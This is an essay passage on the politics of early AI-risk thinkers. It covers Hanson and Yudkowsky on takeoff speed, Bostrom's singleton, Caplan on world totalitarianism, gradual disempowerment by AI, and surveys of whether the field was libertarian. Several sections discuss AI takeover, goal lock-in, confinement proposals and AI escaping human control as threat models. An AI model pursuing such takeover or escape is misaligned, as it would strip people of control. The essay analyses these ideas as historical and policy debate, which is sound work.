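Both men made predictions in 2008 that now look wrong. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design, which is fairly close to how companies now build AI. Yudkowsky mocked the idea of buying a supercomputer and running the best available neural networks on it. He allowed that researchers without deep insight might use huge amounts of hardware to push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, which is roughly what happened. But he thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree.

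Hanson predicted the source of AI ability better than Yudkowsky did. He wrote in 2011 that it would come mainly from content and computing power, with architecture adding comparatively little. In *Foom Update*, Hanson (2022) noted that the impressive new systems had fairly simple designs, learned from enormous amounts of data and did almost nothing to improve themselves. The best of them were also not much better than the second and third best. But Yudkowsky was right that an AI that could do one difficult human job could learn many others. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to expect a large population of specialists trading skills, whereas today a single model writes software, translates and answers medical questions.

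The leading companies are still close together, and the best models with freely downloadable weights, which are Chinese, are only months behind. This supports Hanson's expectation that rivals would keep up. It also weakens Yudkowsky's argument about apples, because AI developers can learn from one another's papers and products even if their machines store knowledge differently. But outsiders can compare only the models that companies let them test, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones, so the real gaps could be larger.

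The use of AI in AI research fits Yudkowsky's view better. AI now writes much of the code at the companies that build it, so the feedback that Hanson found missing in 2022 has begun, and those companies can keep the results to themselves. But writing code is different from having the ideas that make AI better. If good ideas are as hard to find as Hanson believed, faster programming could speed up progress without putting one company far ahead of the others.

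Yudkowsky's feedback loop would become much stronger if AI could replace the best human researchers. But several companies might reach that point within a few months of one another, so even a fast takeoff could have several leaders.

Settling the matter would require comparing the gap between companies with the speed of progress. Suppose the doubling time fell from a year to a month while the nearest rival stayed three months behind. The leader's advantage would grow from about 1.2 times to 8 times, which would support Yudkowsky. If the rival closed the gap to about a week, the advantage would stay near 1.2 times, as Hanson would expect. To find out, outsiders would need to test the companies' unreleased models, because the strongest ones may spend months doing research before they are released.

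### When speed does not settle the politics

Yudkowsky's wish for a world government did not come only from his forecast of a fast takeoff. In 2008 he wrote that if minds could not improve themselves fast enough to take over, he would want uploads to set up a central operating system under a constitution, perhaps controlled by majority vote. Without one, he still feared a wasteful struggle over space and the torture of captive minds, which the Sysop was meant to prevent. Evidence for a slow takeoff would therefore not have brought him all the way to Hanson's politics.

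In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky expected that a fast takeoff would not produce a kind ruler by default. He thought researchers with a shallow understanding would build an AI that changed itself haphazardly, and its goals might shift as it did so. Once it was clever enough to protect its goals from further change, it would permanently keep whatever goals it had by then. The Sysop and its successors were designs for avoiding this outcome.

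Yudkowsky also argued that people could be left behind even if AIs traded every improvement with one another, because humans could not upgrade their brains like programs. He compared humanity to a country that nobody can invest in and that cannot adopt any new technology. Hanson relied on his argument that machines would protect the property law they shared with humans. The two disagreed here about whether competition among machines would keep people safe, which the speed of the leading project would not settle.

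## Is competition or central power the greater danger?

Hanson trusted competition among machines to protect people. Bostrom feared that competition, left alone for long enough, would eliminate most of what people value. That was one reason he wanted a singleton, a world order with a single authority at the top. The economist Bryan Caplan thought such an authority was the greater danger. Their disagreement was about what would happen over centuries or longer, so a slow takeoff with many competing projects would not settle it.

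### What selection might remove

In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argued against the comfortable belief that evolution leads to better forms of life. He told the SL4 mailing list that the essay was about how some "upward" trajectories could end in dystopia. Minds might become more capable and complex while losing what made their lives worth living.

Bostrom's main examples concern uploads, which could copy and alter themselves. People enjoy music, jokes, games and idle talk, and he suggested that many of these tastes evolved as displays of ability, because a good joke is hard to fake and shows a quick mind. Uploads might have easier ways to prove their abilities, such as letting a customer inspect their code. Those who deleted their wish for leisure could then work longer, earn more and pay for more copies of themselves.

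Consciousness might disappear in the same way. An upload could hire one specialised program to do its arithmetic, another to handle language and a third to plan. If businesses assembled from such programs did better than whole minds, the economy might go on growing with nobody left to experience anything. This could happen only if consciousness uses resources and a mind can function without it. If every sufficiently intelligent system is conscious, selection cannot remove consciousness. Nobody knows which is the case.

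Selection can act on even a slight disadvantage. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson noted that space colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to reproduce will be outnumbered. Suppose two groups start out equal. One puts everything into growth and expands by 10 per cent in each period, while the other spends a little on music and rest and expands by 9 per cent. After 100 periods the faster group is about 2.5 times as large as the slower one, or (1.10 ÷ 1.09)¹⁰⁰. After 500 periods it is about 96 times as large, and the slower group's share has fallen from half to about 1 per cent.

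But the slower group also grows, to about 5,500 times its original size after 100 periods, and its members might not mind being a minority. They lose out only if the faster group can rob them, outvote them or reach scarce resources first. They could also avoid falling further behind by postponing their pleasures until the competition ended, provided they still wanted those pleasures by then. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest where property is insecure and the competition lasts long enough to change what the competitors want.

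Bostrom's remedy was for a singleton to reshape what he called the fitness function, changing which traits allow a mind to multiply. In the example, a tax that took a tenth of the faster group's growth would slow it from 10 to 9 per cent and keep the two groups equal. Although the tax is mild, the authority collecting it would have to assess everyone, stop anyone from hiding or leaving, and keep doing so for as long as competition might resume. This is a much bigger job than preventing wars, so a singleton that addressed Bostrom's fear of evolution would be more intrusive than the nearly invisible one he sometimes described.

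### A race across space

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) built a mathematical model of competition in space to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations. He thought economists could improve on astronomers' guesses about how such civilisations would behave.

In the model, a "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star, builds an economy there and launches more seeds. Hanson assumed that whoever arrives first keeps the oasis, since it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim to a star that nobody has reached. Colonists start with varied aims, but after many generations the front of the expanding wave will consist of those who travel at the highest sustainable speed, because the others will have fallen behind.

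At the front of colonization, an average of only one seed from each oasis survives to settle another. If more survived, some colonists could accept heavier losses to move faster, and they would pull ahead of the rest. An oasis that launches a thousand seeds therefore loses 999 of them on average, along with the resources used to make and launch them. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling, leaves the slow-burning trunks and moves on.

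Bostrom cited this model in favour of a singleton, but Hanson's paper makes no recommendation about government and leaves property rights and other kinds of coordination among colonies to later research. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) retold the story for general readers and said he was neither praising nor criticising this future. Whether it repelled him would depend on "the other realistic options on the table". He thought the colonists could find value and happiness in their hard lives, much as he later argued about ems. He gave at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5 per cent of humanity's descendants in a million years.

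The 2008 chapter also gives a reason to think the race would not ruin everything behind it. Hanson assumed that travel between stars took so many resources that conquering a developed oasis would use up more than the oasis was worth. Colonists who chose to stay could then hold their home indefinitely and live more or less as they liked, and a few of them could repopulate a whole region after the front had passed. Life at the front would be as harsh as in the 1998 model, but the much larger territory behind it would reflect whatever the people who stayed wanted, within the limits of what the front had left them.

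*Space races*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raises another doubt about Hanson's result. If a civilisation can send probes over very long distances, it needs only a few generations of colonies to spread, so selection has little time to work. Hanson explicitly assumed that no seed could reliably make a single very long voyage, and his result depends on that assumption as much as on the absence of government.

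### Losing control without a coup

Competition has already changed how nearly everyone lives without anyone having chosen it. Assadi's example in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so they became more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Assadi calls a future of this kind "evolutionary", meaning that competition leads the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The term doesn't imply that the result is bad, and many people today would rather live in the world that farming eventually made possible.

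Modern countries often seem to ignore competitive pressure. Many, for instance, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi replies that this freedom may be temporary. People are now much richer than they need to be to survive, and technology changes too quickly for selection to favour the institutions that suit it best. If growth reaches its limits and population catches up with wealth, people struggling to get by will be less able to ignore competitive pressure.

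Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong agreements among several powers, or defences so good that a community can ignore its competitors. If such a future is inevitable without at least one of these, it is at least as likely as all three being absent. Someone who gives each condition a 50 per cent chance, supposing the earlier ones have failed, has to accept at least a one-in-eight chance of an evolutionary future. To bring that minimum below 1 per cent, they would need to give each condition a chance of nearly 80 per cent. The calculation assumes that only these conditions could prevent an evolutionary future, but people might keep some control of the future in a way that Assadi did not list.

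*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) brought the argument much closer to the present, with a scenario that requires no spaceships or uploads. People lose power gradually, without anyone using AI to stage a coup. Companies replace workers with AI because competitors who do so have lower costs. Governments come to rely on AI for tax revenue, administration and defence, so they have less reason to keep their citizens healthy, educated or content. AI also produces more and more of what people read and watch. Each change makes the others harder to resist, because people who have lost their economic importance have less influence over the laws that might restore it.

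Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. States that live on oil money offer some support for this, since many tax their citizens lightly and answer to them very little. Norway, an exception, was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so institutions that are already strong may survive when a government no longer needs taxpayers. But Norway's government still needs its citizens as workers, and in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI would remove that need too.

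This also complicates the choice between competition and central power, because competition among states could leave each with a government that no longer needs its people, a danger Drexler warned about in 1986. Citizens would then have reason to fear their own government as well as rival states.

### A government without rivals

Caplan made his case in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. In extracts posted on Econlib (2005), he began with how totalitarian regimes had ended. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years before military defeat destroyed it. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping allowed the Chinese to return to relatively normal lives. Caplan asked whether such regimes are short-lived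 by nature or whether the world was lucky.

Caplan thought the weak point of totalitarian regimes was succession. A regime founded by fanatics has to find new leaders who believe as strongly as the founders did. If future leaders learn about the outside world, they may lose their faith, but if the regime shields them from foreign ideas, the country will fall dangerously behind freer rivals. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma because there would be no freer country to learn about or fall behind. Technology could help it too. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists the advances that worried Caplan, including better surveillance and longer lives for dictators, which would make successions less frequent.

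Econlib (2008) quotes Caplan as putting the chance at 5 per cent that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. In the chapter, he also put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25 per cent if it fell to one. If those were the only two possibilities, his overall figure would imply about a 20 per cent chance of a single world state. He acknowledged that his numbers are guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows how much of the danger he attributed to having only one government.

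80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address global problems, thinks the risk is much lower than Caplan estimated, because most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would not be perpetual. But Caplan's estimate was for a regime that lasted a thousand years, so this objection does not apply to it. 80,000 Hours also thinks some increase in global cooperation is probably worth the risk, though it is unsure how to weigh the two.

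Caplan feared that people would create a world government to escape some other catastrophe. He believed that totalitarian movements had demanded great sacrifices to solve problems that were often more tolerable than they seemed, and he warned that exaggerated fears of doom could lead to such demands again. He wrote that people calling for countries to unite against threats to humanity should consider that "unification itself is the greater threat", though he added that he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

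Bostrom accepted much of this. "If a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad," he wrote, and he knew no rival could correct it. He differed from Caplan mainly in thinking that a world without a singleton might be in even greater danger.

Hanson, whose model supplied one of Bostrom's arguments, has also come to warn against world government. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, a post from the 2020s, he starts from futarchy, his plan for choosing policies through betting markets. If futarchy worked well, organisations could grow larger without becoming clumsy, and countries might form bigger alliances or even a single government. The companion post *Dangers of Competent Governance* proposes judging governance by preference, effectiveness and adaptiveness. A world government could do well on the first two but fail on the third. It might very efficiently give people what they asked for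 while their goals slowly became harmful, with no other society whose success could reveal the mistake.

An incompetent world government would carry out some of its mistaken policies less thoroughly than a competent one. Hanson's worry therefore applies even to a benevolent government, while Caplan's applies mainly to a cruel one.

### How long a bad government would last

The legal scholar Ilya Somin made a similar case in his 2017 essay *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*. He supports free trade and nearly open borders, and he opposes a world state because nobody could emigrate from it. In a later version for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, he imagines a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. Its chance of becoming one within a century would be 63 per cent. Somin gives the figure as 37 per cent, which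 is its chance of staying democratic.

How much this matters depends on how easily the dictatorship could end. If it also had a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a democracy again, the world would be democratic about half the time over the very long run. If the chance of recovery were a hundred times smaller, dictatorships would last 10,000 years on average and the world would be democratic only about 1 per cent of the time. Bostrom has to believe either that a good singleton would hardly ever go bad or that people could recover if it did. He cannot rely much on recovery, because he thought a singleton with good surveillance might last for ever.

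Every totalitarian state so far has had rivals, so history offers little evidence of how one would fare without them. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice without relaxing its control, despite having a rich democracy next door. This weakens Caplan's argument that succession usually softens such regimes, although the country's poverty fits his view that isolation has drawbacks. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns is closer to a state without rivals, since it severely restricted foreign contact from the 1630s. The regime was authoritarian rather than totalitarian, and it lasted until 1868, only fifteen years after American warships arrived. This is some evidence that isolation helps a government stay in power and that outsiders can bring it down.

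Competition can also do permanent damage. Assadi points out that it may change what people value. Descendants who later gained the power to stop competing would still choose according to the values that competition had produced, and might see nothing to put right. Uploads that had lost all interest in leisure, for example, would not miss it, whereas people under a dictatorship usually know what is wrong with it.

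The technologies that could prevent this drift are much the same as those Caplan feared. Assadi suggests that AI systems with fixed goals could preserve a society's values indefinitely, and that leaders who did not age could stay in office and avoid the changes each new generation brings. Such a society could resist both corruption and reform. If Americans had been able to make their values permanent in 1800, for example, they might have preserved slavery.

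### Whether competitors can restrain themselves

People who reject a world government have to hope that independent powers can agree on limits and keep to them. Somin thinks they often can, because a few large powers cause most global problems and could solve them together. His best example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which greatly reduced the pollution that was destroying the ozone layer.

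The treaty was an unusually easy case. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals and developed substitutes, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so nobody had to accept a lasting disadvantage. By contrast, groups that agreed to grow at 9 per cent instead of 10 would have to resist temptation in every period, and the reward for cheating would keep compounding. But a group that secretly grew at 9.1 per cent would need about 5,000 periods to gain the 96-fold lead that open competition gives in 500, so inspectors would have many chances to catch it.

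Somin's approach also does not address the danger that led Bostrom to consider mass surveillance, since agreements among great powers cannot by themselves stop a small group from releasing a pathogen. For this reason Huemer (2020), who had long been sympathetic to libertarianism, found existential risk the only argument against it that was hard to answer. In *The Case for Tyranny*, he thought this argument supported a fairly intrusive state. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* replies that a global government powerful enough to prevent such attacks would probably increase the overall risk to humanity's survival.

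In space, enforcement would be harder still. In March 1998 the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested on a mailing list that colonists might enforce property rights against one another by attacking the descendants of anyone who had jumped ahead. Hanson answered that the resources needed to catch such people would grow roughly exponentially with their lead, and that by the time anyone arrived in force, those ahead would already have launched new seeds. Colonists who shared an ancestor might keep discipline among themselves, but they would still fear falling behind the neighbouring group.

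Ten years later Hanson described when an agreement might work. While the economy around Earth was growing and innovating quickly, later ships would be richer and more advanced, and could overtake any that left early. Once growth slowed, nobody could catch the leaders, and "the competition genie would be out of the bottle". So for space, at least, people could wait a long time to decide whether they needed a singleton, as long as they decided before growth slowed.

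Governments would have much less time to decide about uploads or AI. Hanson's ems would live so fast that selection could change what most minds wanted before human governments finished negotiating.

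## Was the early field libertarian?

The early AI risk thinkers were not all libertarians, though critics often describe them as a libertarian movement. They argued about whether the world needs a single government, which doesn't sound like a libertarian debate, and at least one of them was a socialist. Hughes (2006), in *Politics of the WTA*, told the Extropians' mailing list that he had been a card-carrying member of the Democratic Socialists of America since 1980.

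Hardly anyone claims that every early thinker was libertarian. A more plausible claim is that libertarians had the most influence. On this view, they started the forums where the field began, paid for much of the early work and influenced who got a hearing, so the exceptions made little difference. Because this claim allows for exceptions, no single one can refute it.

### Who makes the claim

In 2001 Hughes wrote in *The Politics of Transhumanism* that transhumanists had generally held "a militant version" of the libertarianism common in American internet culture, but that they were becoming more diverse.

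Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, doubts that transhumanists' move away from libertarianism went very deep. She describes the Extropians as "decidedly libertarian" and often hostile to the idea of government. By the late 1990s this reputation was a liability, so Bostrom, Hughes and Pearce created new organisations to escape it. In 2002 Hughes advised transhumanists to accept government action on safety and fair access, partly because it would win them public support. Gleiberman regards this as rebranding. She notes that effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and took up many of Bostrom's concerns, still promote prediction markets, cryptocurrencies and charter cities, as the Extropians did.

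The continuity she finds is real and suggests a lasting taste for market experiments. But Hughes had been a socialist for more than twenty years before he gave that advice. And in the same year, Bostrom defended pre-emptive military force against countries that refused to regulate nanotechnology, a position no one trying to sound respectable would have chosen.

Dale Carrico, a scholar of rhetoric who spent years criticising transhumanists on his blog, judged their politics more by their habits of thought than by their party loyalties. He argued that futurists treat political conflicts as engineering problems, and that this protects whoever already holds power, even if the futurist votes for the left. How futurists vote is therefore not evidence against his argument. But Soviet planners also treated politics as engineering, so the habit Carrico describes is not specifically libertarian.

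The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the best-known recent criticism of this circle. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, says their 2024 paper tries to explain why so many people want to build AGI. Gebru and Torres trace the motive to eugenics. Extropianism, which Globaia summarises as a libertarian variant of transhumanism, is only one part of the bundle. Morris's *What is TESCREALism* reports that they consider the likely results of these ideas authoritarian. A hostile reply, Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, takes Torres's main complaint to be about extreme thought experiments, such as Bostrom's argument that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh many present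 deaths. Their accusation therefore differs from Hughes's, and evidence that the field was not libertarian would do little to answer it.

Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) comes closer to describing the field as libertarian. He writes that the dominant narratives in existential risk studies combine philosophy, utopian fantasy and corporate interests with "cyberlibertarian ideologies", though he acknowledges that the field is not monolithic.

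### What they recommended

The proposals are the most direct evidence, and most are not libertarian. Bell and More wanted no state, and Hanson relied mainly on property and contract. But Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Goertzel, Hughes, Hibbard and Drexler gave a large role to governments or to a single guardian machine.

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, reviewed the proposals made up to about 2014. They sorted these into actions by society, external constraints on AI, and ways to make an AI safe through its internal design. The proposals for society ranged from ignoring the problem to banning AGI. For the medium term, they found the most promising ideas to be regulation, merging people with machines, confining an AGI so that it could not affect the outside world, building one that only answered questions, and giving it motives that made it easier to control. For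 the long term, they preferred machines that learned human values or had humanlike minds.

Sotala worked at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky had founded, so a researcher could publicly favour regulation even there. But five of the seven ideas are about how to design or confine the machine. The review also lists proposals without measuring how many people supported each one.

### What they called themselves

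Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, ran a series of surveys of LessWrong readers. The first, *Survey Results* from 2009, is the best statistical evidence for calling the early field libertarian.

| LessWrong survey | Respondents | Libertarian | Liberal | Socialist or social democratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 45% | 38% | 12% |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 32% | 34% | 27% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 30% | 36% | 28% |
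| 2014 | about 1,500 | 25% | 28% | 39% |

The 2009 percentages leave out 28 people whose answers Alexander could not classify. Including them lowers the libertarian share to 37 per cent. The later surveys also gave an example of each label, such as the Scandinavian countries for "socialist", so some people who called themselves libertarians in 2009 may have chosen another label in 2011.

Even so, the early readers were probably more libertarian than later ones. The number of libertarians grew from 62 to 352 between the first two surveys, but the total number of respondents grew faster. A reader who analysed the *2011 Survey Results* found that people who had been in the community longest were more likely to be libertarian. He suggested this was because LessWrong had grown out of Overcoming Bias, a relatively libertarian blog.

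Respondents to the 2009 survey also reported whose version of the singularity they accepted. Of the 114 who had an opinion, 85 chose Yudkowsky's, in which one machine overtakes the world, and 29 chose Hanson's, in which markets and property survive. They were agreeing with a prediction, which some may have disliked. But even in this sample, the most libertarian of the four, politics had not led most of those with an opinion to the more market-friendly forecast.

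These surveys describe an audience, not the people who wrote the proposals. In Alexander's 2011 survey, only 519 of the 1,090 respondents posted on the site, and 43 worked in AI. More of them chose an engineered pandemic (194) than unfriendly AI (180) as the catastrophe they feared most. Some people closest to the community never took part. In the *2012 survey results*, Alexander mentioned one friend who missed the survey because she mostly used the chat channel, and another who mostly went to meetings. The four surveys also came late, the first of them nine years after Yudkowsky founded his institute.

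The World Transhumanist Association asked its members "How would you describe your politics?" in 2003 and 2005. Hughes published the answers in 2006 because critics were calling the association socialist. He counted 23 per cent of members as libertarians in 2003 and 22 per cent in 2005, or 17 and 15 per cent without "European liberals". Only 4 per cent called themselves anarcho-capitalists in the first survey and 2 per cent in the second. Left-wing members, from American liberals to communists, made up 35 per cent and then 38 per cent. Many of the rest were moderates, had no politics or hoped for some future system beyond left and right.

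Hughes later said that left-wingers outnumbered libertarians and conservatives by two to one in the association's surveys, but his own figures give ratios of about 1.3 to one in 2003 and 1.6 to one in 2005. They still show that libertarians were a minority two years after he described transhumanist politics as generally libertarian. However, Bostrom and Pearce founded the association partly for people who disliked Extropian politics, so it probably attracted fewer libertarians than the movement as a whole.

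It was also a survey of transhumanists in general. *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds 2008) reported that almost a third of respondents to the third survey expected new technologies to cause an "abrupt, cataclysmic" change worldwide by 2040. Most therefore did not expect this, and those who did may not have been thinking of AI.

Other surveys found a similar mixture. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that Bostrom and Hughes founded in the mid-2000s, published results from a 2012 survey in which transhumanists were alike in almost every way except politics. No political group had a majority, and supporters and opponents of government were far apart. In 2013 the IEET surveyed more than 400 of its readers, nearly half of whom called themselves "technoprogressive", a label for left-leaning transhumanists. According to the IEET's *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism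 and Singularitarianism*, 58 per cent of the radical leftists supported singularitarianism, the movement built around the coming of superintelligence, compared with 45 per cent of everyone else.

That result weakens one explanation of why libertarians might be drawn to the subject, which is that people have little need of politics if they think superintelligence will arrive whatever governments do and that only a few programmers can make it safe. The idea of a sudden break with the existing order also appeals to revolutionaries. The IEET's readers leaned left, so the survey cannot show how many singularitarians there were of each kind.

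### Money and a place on the stage

Peter Thiel's donations are good evidence that libertarians mattered to the early field. He gave the Singularity Institute $100,000 in 2006, then became its leading donor for several years and eventually gave it more than $1.6 million. He was clearly a libertarian. In 2009 he wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, and he helped fund research into independent settlements at sea, much like the one Tom W. Bell had imagined for the Extropians.

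A donor can shape a field by funding some people to work in it full time while others work in their spare time, even if the money changes nobody's mind. Yudkowsky could think about AI full time, while Hibbard and Hughes had university jobs in other subjects, and no donor of comparable wealth paid them to develop a plan for regulation.

Yet the work Thiel supported was not libertarian. When Thiel began donating, Yudkowsky's published plan was a machine that would act on the combined wishes of humanity, and Yudkowsky had refused to build libertarianism into it. Thiel later turned against this circle. In four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, he argued that fear of catastrophe could lead people to accept a tyrannical world government, which he identified with the Antichrist. He said the Antichrist of this century would want to stop all science, and he named Yudkowsky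 and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of such a figure.

The lectures are better evidence about 2025 than about 2006. Yudkowsky first called publicly for a worldwide halt in 2023. Before that, he wanted neither a regulatory agency nor a world government, so a libertarian donor had less to object to.

Thiel's money also became a much smaller part of the total. Bell and Taillandier put investment in AI safety since 2015 at more than $300 million, citing Open Philanthropy. That foundation's main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has given heavily to the Democratic Party. His money came too late to shape the field in its early years, when a few hundred thousand dollars could pay for much of an institute.

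In May 2006 the Singularity Institute helped to organise the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University. Three days before it, Hibbard (2006), who had read the speakers' statements on the Summit's website, complained in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that no speaker seemed likely to argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. He thought Bostrom might support regulation, but knew of nothing Bostrom had written in favour of regulating AI in particular. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had supported rules for biotechnology and nanotechnology, but believed that a greater intelligence would always find a way around measures designed by a lesser one. Hibbard asked why the organisers had not invited Hughes, whom he called the obvious choice.

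His complaint supports part of the claim, because an institute with a libertarian donor had helped to arrange a major public event at which no speaker clearly argued that elected governments should allow AI and regulate it. But while some speakers wanted to build AI as fast as they safely could, another was Bill McKibben, an environmental writer who wanted to prohibit the new technologies altogether, a position far from libertarian.

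Hughes had a similar complaint about his own organisation. By his account, libertarians and singularitarians campaigned in 2009 to take over the board of the World Transhumanist Association and pushed out the left, and Thiel's money then helped them dominate the movement. Hughes was on the losing side, so he may have exaggerated. By 2009, Bostrom had been running his own institute at Oxford for several years, and the association had little control over research on AI risk.

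### A division among liberals

Bell and Taillandier give a more accurate account of transhumanist politics than the label "libertarian" does. They begin in the 1920s with two British socialists, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, who hoped science would help replace capitalism and the nation state. During and after the Cold War, transhumanists moved towards liberalism in the broad sense, from social democrats to libertarians. By the 1990s these liberals disagreed sharply about the state.

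Max More described Extropian politics as "a politics of individual behaviour". He expected people to cooperate rationally once nobody coerced them. He also thought that concern for equality did not justify interfering with individual rights.

Bostrom wanted states and companies to coordinate globally. He doubted that markets would protect humanity from extinction, because preventing a distant catastrophe earns little today. Even on human enhancement, where many transhumanists wanted to leave the choice to individuals, he thought governments should subsidise enhancements that benefited society and outlaw harmful ones. But he did not want to abolish capitalism or the state. Bell and Taillandier find his politics conservative in effect, because he hoped to keep the existing balance of power fairly stable until superintelligence arrived and its benefits could be shared.

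Taillandier also uses the word "conservative" in *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, which compares libertarian, liberal and conservative visions of the posthuman future. One theme is the effort to preserve intelligence and civilisation over the long term by reducing existential risk.

Despite these disagreements, Bell and Taillandier find that most transhumanists share three assumptions:

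- Changing human nature will do more for human flourishing than designing better institutions.
- Scientific or economic elites have a vital part to play in deciding humanity's priorities. Bell and Taillandier call this "vanguardism".
- Humanity and its descendants matter more than the claims of nations and states. Most transhumanists also want to extend human life into space.

The assumption about elites fits the early AI risk thinkers best. Yudkowsky planned for a few programmers to start a machine that would transform everyone's life. Bostrom wanted governments to select the right experts and listen to them, and More expected a small group of pioneers to show the way. Hibbard is an exception because he relied on a mass movement to make governments act.

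The assumption about human nature fits the early field less well. Yudkowsky put his hopes in the design of a machine's mind, which is similar in spirit. But Hughes and Hibbard wanted new public agencies, and Bostrom's main remedies in 2019, policing and global governance, also relied on institutions.

Bell and Taillandier chose More and Bostrom as two of the most influential transhumanists and do not claim to cover everyone. They say little about Yudkowsky, Hanson or Hibbard. They describe Drexler as a libertarian futurist, a label that fits his work on markets in computing better than his plan for an alliance of democracies. They also present Goertzel's phrase "AI vanguardism" as a libertarian criticism of Bostrom, although Goertzel had himself attacked Extropianism.

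### How much of the claim survives

Bostrom and Yudkowsky were as central to the field as anybody, and they recommended neither a minimal state nor an unregulated market, so the libertarian reading can't be defended just by calling Hibbard and Hughes marginal. That defense would be strong if democratic regulation were the only alternative to libertarianism. Hibbard was not ignored entirely, since Sotala and Yampolskiy cite at least eight of his works, as many as they list for Yudkowsky in their corrected references. But most of those works are about the design of AI, and no important project adopted his plan for regulation.

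Bostrom's paper on mass surveillance appeared in 2019 and Yudkowsky's demand for a worldwide ban in 2023, so neither is evidence of what people believed in 2005. Even without them, the early record includes Drexler's alliance of democracies (1986), Yudkowsky's guardian machine (2001), Bostrom's defence of pre-emptive force (2002) and Goertzel's AI Nanny (2011). The libertarian reading is most accurate for the decade after *Extropy* first appeared in 1988, when Extropians ran the main meeting place and Bostrom and Yudkowsky were newcomers to it.

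The hardest objection is that a guardian machine like the Sysop, which would protect property and otherwise leave people alone, would enforce something close to a libertarian order. Yudkowsky called himself a former libertarian in 2004, and his earlier politics may well have influenced the design. But the scheme began with an equal division of the solar system, and nobody could have declined the machine's protection. The Sysop would also simply have taken control, whereas Robert Nozick, the philosopher whose defence of the minimal state More admired, thought that even a state limited to protection had to arise without violating anyone's rights.

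The objection is weaker against Coherent Extrapolated Volition because the proposal did not specify the result, and a libertarian complained that it would let a majority coerce a minority.

The claim is therefore right about the Extropians, the field's most prominent early donor and the largest group of LessWrong readers in 2009, but wrong about what the two most influential thinkers, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, wanted done. Both shared the libertarians' low expectations of ordinary democratic politics, though for different reasons. Max More objected to government because it coerced people. Yudkowsky thought that legislators would not understand AI well enough to regulate it, and Bostrom thought that separate states would fail to cooperate when their security was at stake. Hibbard and Hughes, who expected more from voters and elected governments, had trouble getting any of them to listen.

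## What the early thinkers overlooked

The early AI risk thinkers disagreed about most political questions, so the subjects they all overlooked are especially revealing. Max More and Tom W. Bell's faith in markets would be enough to explain why they ignored the power of large companies. But if Bostrom and Yudkowsky ignored it too, there must be another cause, because neither wanted markets to run the world.

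Here, a blind spot is a subject that writers with opposed prescriptions all neglected. Some shared neglect happens by chance. If six writers each independently had an even chance of taking up a subject, all six would miss it about one time in 64. These writers would have missed subjects together more often, since they read the same mailing lists and answered one another's arguments. A passing mention does not count as addressing a danger, which requires some account of how it would come about and what people could do to prevent it.

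### Who commands an AI that works

Hibbard expected an AI's owners to choose its values. In 2003 he argued that powerful people and institutions would see that the singularity threatened their position and would manipulate it to protect themselves. He noticed that the Singularity Institute's guidelines left words such as "good" and "mistaken" undefined, so a wealthy organisation could define them to suit itself. He thought the dangerous machines would be those able to form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people.

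In his 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, Hibbard called the chance of AI escaping all human control the "technical risk" and the chance of AI helping a small group dominate everyone else the "political risk". He complained that well-known experts played down the dangers of AI because they considered only the technical risk, which they did not take seriously. Muehlhauser had written three days earlier that he was not sure whether the technical or the political problems were harder.

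Bostrom also saw the political risk. His 2005 note lists extreme inequality, such as that caused by an elite group or one person with a decisive lead, among the problems a singleton might prevent. He deserves credit for including it, but it is one item in a list, and the remedy is another very powerful authority.

Yudkowsky invented a character called Dennis, who thinks it would be fair for him to own the world outright. In 2004 Yudkowsky asked readers to suppose that "we filter out" every AI project run by a Dennis, and then asked whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over. He did not say who would do the filtering. His own project relied mainly on the programmers' consciences. He told them that adjusting the machine once it was running would amount to taking over the world, but he gave nobody outside the project the power to stop them.

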